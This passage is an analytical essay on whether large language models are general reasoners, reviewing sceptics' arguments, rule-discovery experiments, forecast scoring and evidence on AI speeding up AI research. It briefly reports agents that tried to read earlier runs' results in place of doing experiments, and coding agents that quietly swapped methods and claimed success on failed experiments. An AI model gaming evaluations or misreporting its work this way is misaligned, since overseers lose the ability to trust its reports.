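The sceptics can call o1 a breakthrough, as Kambhampati and Chollet in effect did, and say that they were right about the older models. They have some support from eggsyntax, who had earlier replied to a proposal for modest changes to architecture and training objectives by saying that such changes belonged under "breakthrough needed". Yet in the November follow-up, eggsyntax took o1 as evidence that LLMs would scale "straight to AGI". If o1 was a breakthrough, eggsyntax was right that scaling alone might not be enough, and the breakthrough came very soon afterwards.

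So neither reading rules out short timelines. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a published debate, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski took o1 as a sign that the leading companies could innovate when existing methods brought diminishing returns. His inference is reasonable, but one quick success is weak evidence about the next one, and OpenAI must have started work on o1 well before eggsyntax asked the question.

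### The sceptics after o1

Sceptics changed their objections after reasoning models appeared. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (2025) that the new models still could not reason reliably beyond their training data. He relied on an Apple study that used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs need at least 1,023 moves, and by the reliability calculation, a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish only 36% of the time. Failure on tall towers can therefore come from rare slips as well as from not understanding the method.

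In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala called a set of failures strong evidence that LLMs would not reach AGI without new breakthroughs. He added that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" the other way, because companies might read his post and train for them. The worry about contaminated tests is sound, but dismissing later success means that nobody can use his examples to check his forecast. New problems of the same kind would avoid this, as the planning tests with freshly randomised names do. Looking back in December 2025, eggsyntax said that when sceptics name a missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it.

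Thane Ruthenis made riskier predictions in *A Bear Case* (2025). He expected reinforcement learning to make LLMs reliable at fixed kinds of task but not to "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so a model can practise millions of times, but there is no comparable check for a business strategy or a choice of research direction. He thought LLMs could solve problems whose solutions were in their training data, and problems very similar to those. He also expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to "math being solved", and said that if they did, his other predictions might fail too.

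Later results have made part of this out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write programs and improve them step by step. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. Two months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The training data may have included problems similar to the Olympiad ones, but the 48-multiplication method was new.

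Some famous problems remain open, so mathematics is not "solved". More importantly, both successes came in fields where checking is comparatively easy, which is where Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to work best. They count against his claim about training data but are much weaker evidence of transfer to work that a program can't check. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, says in *Large Language Models Are General but Not That General* that developers improve LLMs' knowledge in a more piecemeal way than most people realise. If each new field needs its own training, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

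Another common objection is that LLMs lack continual learning. A typical LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't build up experience as an employee does. Egg Syntax has said that such models learn and then forget, much as people remember a six-digit confirmation code just long enough to type it in. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that LLMs have made no progress at all on six problems, including continual learning. The planning results make that claim hard to defend for two of the others, generalisation and reliability.

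The software engineer ezyang (2026) argues more specifically that a scaffold can supply documents and notes, but nobody can learn what happens when a feature goes live until it does. The evaluation group METR tracks AI progress by how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete, and ezyang expects the trend to change once tasks need more context than scaffolding can provide.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts the sceptics' premise but disputes their conclusion. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, if the latest big discovery is t years old, the chance of waiting more than another x years for the next is t/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for a comparable discovery is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within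 three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He treats these waits as upper bounds, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. Companies also already own the computers that a new method would need. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had.

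The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another discovery as important as the transformer. Even the median, 2035, is eight years after Aschenbrenner's date, and eight years is enough for a ten-year safety programme to produce most of its results. The wait for AGI could be longer, since it might need a particular discovery, or several. Still, few of the sceptics in this debate expect a long wait. Ruthenis, who thinks LLMs are a dead end, guessed in 2025 that the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years.

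## The author's experiment and revised forecasts

By January 2025, eggsyntax had spent half a year weighing other people's tests of LLMs, and then ran one with Nicky Case, called *Numberwang* after a comedy sketch about a game show with incomprehensible rules. They wanted to know whether a model could do a very simple version of scientific research by forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment and revising the hypothesis when the result contradicted it. If models can't do all of this alone, a scientist who directs a handful of them might still work a few times faster. But nobody could leave a thousand of them to work on a problem unsupervised, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's forecast requires.

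### Guessing rules about lists

The psychologist Peter Wason published the original version of the task in 1960 (the post gives the year as 2019). He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, which they had to find by proposing other triples. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Most people guessed a narrower rule and proposed triples that fitted it. About 20% found the right rule. This experiment is different from Wason's card-turning puzzle.

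Eggsyntax and Case wrote 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and drew ten that spanned their own estimates of difficulty. The easiest was Wason's rule. In the hardest, each number is the first non-zero digit of the previous number divided by 17. Eleven models made one attempt at each rule. A model saw three lists that obeyed the rule, then proposed five more in each round and was told which of them obeyed it, for up to 19 rounds. It was instructed to write down six simple hypotheses each time and try to falsify them. Claude 3.6 Sonnet marked the lists and the final answers, with instructions to be lenient.

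In one game, the hidden rule was that the length of the list must be a prime number. The three examples contained five, three and seven numbers. The first hypothesis from OpenAI's o1-preview was that each number shares a factor with another number in its list. It tested five lists of three numbers, and all five passed. One of them was 4, 9, 25, in which no two numbers share a factor, so it dropped the hypothesis. Next it tried zero, negative numbers, decimals, repeats and an empty list, and only the decimals and the empty list failed. In the third round every one-number list failed, and in the fourth every two-number list passed. With 15 rounds left, o1-preview then answered that any list of at least two whole numbers was acceptable. It had not tried any list of more than three numbers, and a single list of four would have refuted its answer.

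A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, identified the rule "there are no repeated numbers" with worse experiments. The right answer was among its first six guesses. It tested one list with a repeat (1, 1, 2, 3, 4), which broke the rule, and after that only lists without repeats, several of them more than once. Its results fitted "no two neighbouring numbers are equal" just as well. Success in this game can therefore depend a good deal on a lucky early guess.

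The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four found none, five found one each, o1-preview found three and Sonnet found four. Sonnet's lead means little, because eggsyntax and Case had developed the prompt mainly on Sonnet, Sonnet marked its own answers, and it found only three rules when they ran it again. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with the smaller models, the reply didn't follow the required data format, a failure that has little to do with scientific reasoning. Otherwise, the main fault was confirmation bias. When evidence contradicted a hypothesis, some models added exceptions to it when they should have abandoned it.

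With ten rules and one attempt at each, a difference of one or two rules could easily be chance. The human comparison was even weaker, because Eggsyntax and Case played only four informal rounds against each other, finding the rule every time in 2 to 11 turns, and Wason's 20% comes from a single rule and a deliberately misleading example. One of the harder rules, a variant of a well-known number sequence, turned out easier than expected, possibly because the models' training data contained so much about the original.

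The scores may also understate what the models could do. A commenter suspected that Sonnet could find 70% of the 60 rules with better software, such as a tool that checks each hypothesis against every list seen so far. Eggsyntax put the chance of achieving this within a day or two of trying at about 30%, but had held back from such improvements to avoid making models better at science. Another commenter thought the test would do harm by giving AI developers something to compete on. Eggsyntax replied that keeping AI safe requires knowing what it can do.

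Eggsyntax and Case called the result ambiguous, with "signs of life" in the best models. A year later the best models were good at this kind of game. Wu, Zhang and Zhang built BBQ-Bench, a set of 20 hidden functions that a player identifies by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of them. Both Gemini and GPT-5.1 beat a group of 12 first-year MIT students, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Gemini needed three queries to identify 3*a* − 10*b* + 5*c*, the fewest that can determine three coefficients.

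The comparison with *Numberwang* isn't exact, since the BBQ-Bench models could run Python code. They also saw the test inputs after each round, and some used them as hints. GPT-5.1 saw how many test inputs contained the letters "ab" and only then worked out that one function checks for them.

The old fault also persisted. GPT-4.1 had to identify a function that shifts each letter of a string by an amount that depends on the letter's alphabetical rank. It kept proposing strings already in alphabetical order, concluded that the shift depended on position, and missed the contradiction when it finally tried a string that wasn't in that order. Collecting more data made it worse at identifying this function. It guessed correctly in 13 of 200 attempts when it saw only the initial samples. In ten longer runs of up to 50 queries each, its only correct guess came before its first query.

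*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested models on the card game Eleusis, in which players try to work out a secret rule for which cards can be played. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds. It ranked only fifth, because players lose points for delay and it waited 4.6 turns on average after reaching the right answer. Most other models guessed too soon. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about a fifth of the time. Louapre had no human baseline, so it's unclear whether people would judge their own guesses any better.

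### Invented worlds

A model that finds a rule about prime numbers or alternating colours may be choosing among familiar rules from its training data. To rule this out, eggsyntax planned a larger experiment, which began in January 2025. A program would randomly generate small worlds with made-up names for everything in them.

One such world might contain eight zorples. Each has a numerical "zibblosity" and either is or isn't "quizzleplistic". An experimenter can splorficate or wuzzle a zorple, and one law might be that splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity. The model is given the names but not the laws. It requests experiments, an automated lab assistant reports the results, and the model must then predict new outcomes or write down the laws. That particular world can't be in any model's training data, although familiar concepts such as doubling are. This seems a fair standard, since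 human scientists also build new theories from familiar mathematics. The experimenters can make a world harder by adding more kinds of object and laws.

Eggsyntax also asked readers to predict the result and say whether a surprising one would change their minds. One commenter expected that only OpenAI's o3 could infer something like Newton's law of motion from distances and times alone, but that every leading model could do so within six months.

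Their predictions are still hard to check. On the series page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax reports that LLMs could do research in these toy worlds, but not reliably. According to a December 2025 comment under the original post, they managed it only up to some level of complexity. In August 2026 the series page still listed the full write-up as forthcoming, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. Eggsyntax hasn't said how many models were tested, how complicated the worlds were or how often the models succeeded. This is a serious gap because eggsyntax declares on the series page that the question of LLM generality has been answered to their own satisfaction.

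The closest published substitute comes from ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. ARIA keeps the details secret so that they won't end up in training data. Its system, Albert, splits the work among several copies of a model. One proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third operates the instruments. The cycle can repeat for up to 24 hours.

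GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every law in a world of cause-and-effect relationships, where GPT-5.5 missed one. But neither found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong laws, so a typical run was probably worse. It also had to seal off old logs after some agents tried to read the results of earlier runs instead of doing the experiments.

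These results fit eggsyntax's brief summary well, since the models succeeded in worlds they couldn't have memorised, but only some of the time. Eggsyntax expects models to become reliable, citing work by METR which suggests that models can later do dependably what they first do only occasionally. ARIA's scores did rise sharply over about six months, but a single benchmark can't establish that the rise will continue.

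### Scoring the forecasts

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* ended with five probabilities, which eggsyntax revised on 8 November 2024 in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. In the table, "prize mark" means a score of 85% on the original ARC puzzles.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | True, if "scale" includes new training methods |
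| LLMs on their own reach the prize mark before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | Probably true |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and a loop, reaches it | 60% | 75% | Very probably true |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% | True in substance |
| The current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Too vague to score strictly |

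Only the second forecast was clearly wrong. In November, eggsyntax still thought the event "quite unlikely", and put most of the added probability on OpenAI's full o1 model already being close to 85%. About six weeks later, o3 passed 85%. That result can be disputed because the run far exceeded the leaderboard's spending limit, and because o3 might not count as an LLM on its own if it worked by search, as Chollet guessed. In December 2025, eggsyntax noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had also "quietly" passed 85%. No hybrid system seems to have done so before o3.

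The next two forecasts are loose in another way. Eggsyntax defined a generation by the jump in computing power between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers no longer publish the figures needed to apply that definition. The footnotes also allow up to 10,000 calls to the model per puzzle. But it would be unreasonable to count either forecast as false, because o3 passed the threshold before GPT-5 existed, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since nearly solved the harder ARC-AGI-2.

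The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If all five forecasts count as true, the June set scores 0.24, with two-thirds of that coming from the second forecast. The four still open in November score 0.19. Three of the five concern the same benchmark, so the scores are weak evidence about eggsyntax's general forecasting skill. They do suggest that eggsyntax, who had just announced a large update towards LLMs, had still not updated enough.

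In December 2025, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all of the sceptical evidence had stopped holding within four months, which is slightly too generous to the November post. The claim was true of obfuscated Blocksworld, but the ARC evidence held until o3 appeared in December 2024.

### Original AI research

The fifth forecast matters most for timelines. Eggsyntax said in a footnote that it couldn't be made precise, refused to bet on it at 65% in either direction, and told readers to feel free to treat it "as bullshit". In November 2024, eggsyntax thought that o1 might already be able to do some original AI research with the right scaffolding, but that the company Sakana AI had overstated its claim to have done this with older models.

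AI systems met a low bar for doing research in 2025. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have LLMs turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a promising method for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards breaks down. A conference that required AI first authors accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. The researchers credited AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing, though people chose the field and approved the plans.

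The failures resemble those in *Numberwang*. In one project the coding agent was supposed to combine two complex methods, but when training ran into time limits, it switched to a simpler, standard method and abandoned the idea it was meant to test. Agents also tended to report success when an experiment had plainly failed. However, Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, and such findings quickly become outdated.

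In October 2026 an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many other results depended. This is original research, and far harder than most machine-learning papers. It isn't AI research, though, and a computer can check a proof, whereas testing an idea for training a model may take weeks of expensive experiments.

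For AI research itself, the best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR adds in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already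 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent Gemini 4 models. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the company measures a speed-up differently from its chief or much changed in a few weeks. The effect outside the companies is also uneven. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, found a sharp rise in discoveries of software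 vulnerabilities, a smaller one in mathematics and no dramatic change in optimisation.

So the forecast is true if "able to do original AI research" means producing some publishable work or substantially speeding up a leading company, but the public evidence doesn't establish it if the phrase means running a research programme without people. Eggsyntax's later wording on the series page is easier to judge. There, eggsyntax gives an 85% chance that LLMs will reach "the point of contributing meaningfully to AI research" if progress continues as expected and developers don't run short of data or computing power. METR's findings are enough to count that as true, even at the low end of the estimates.

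The same undated statement gives an 80% chance that LLMs will reach AGI. Any AGI could surely contribute to AI research, so the two figures together imply a 94% chance that LLMs will reach AGI once they have begun to contribute. That leaves very little chance that LLMs will speed up research for years and then stall before reaching AGI. This forecast has no deadline either, so someone who agreed with it completely could still expect AGI in 2028 or in 2045.
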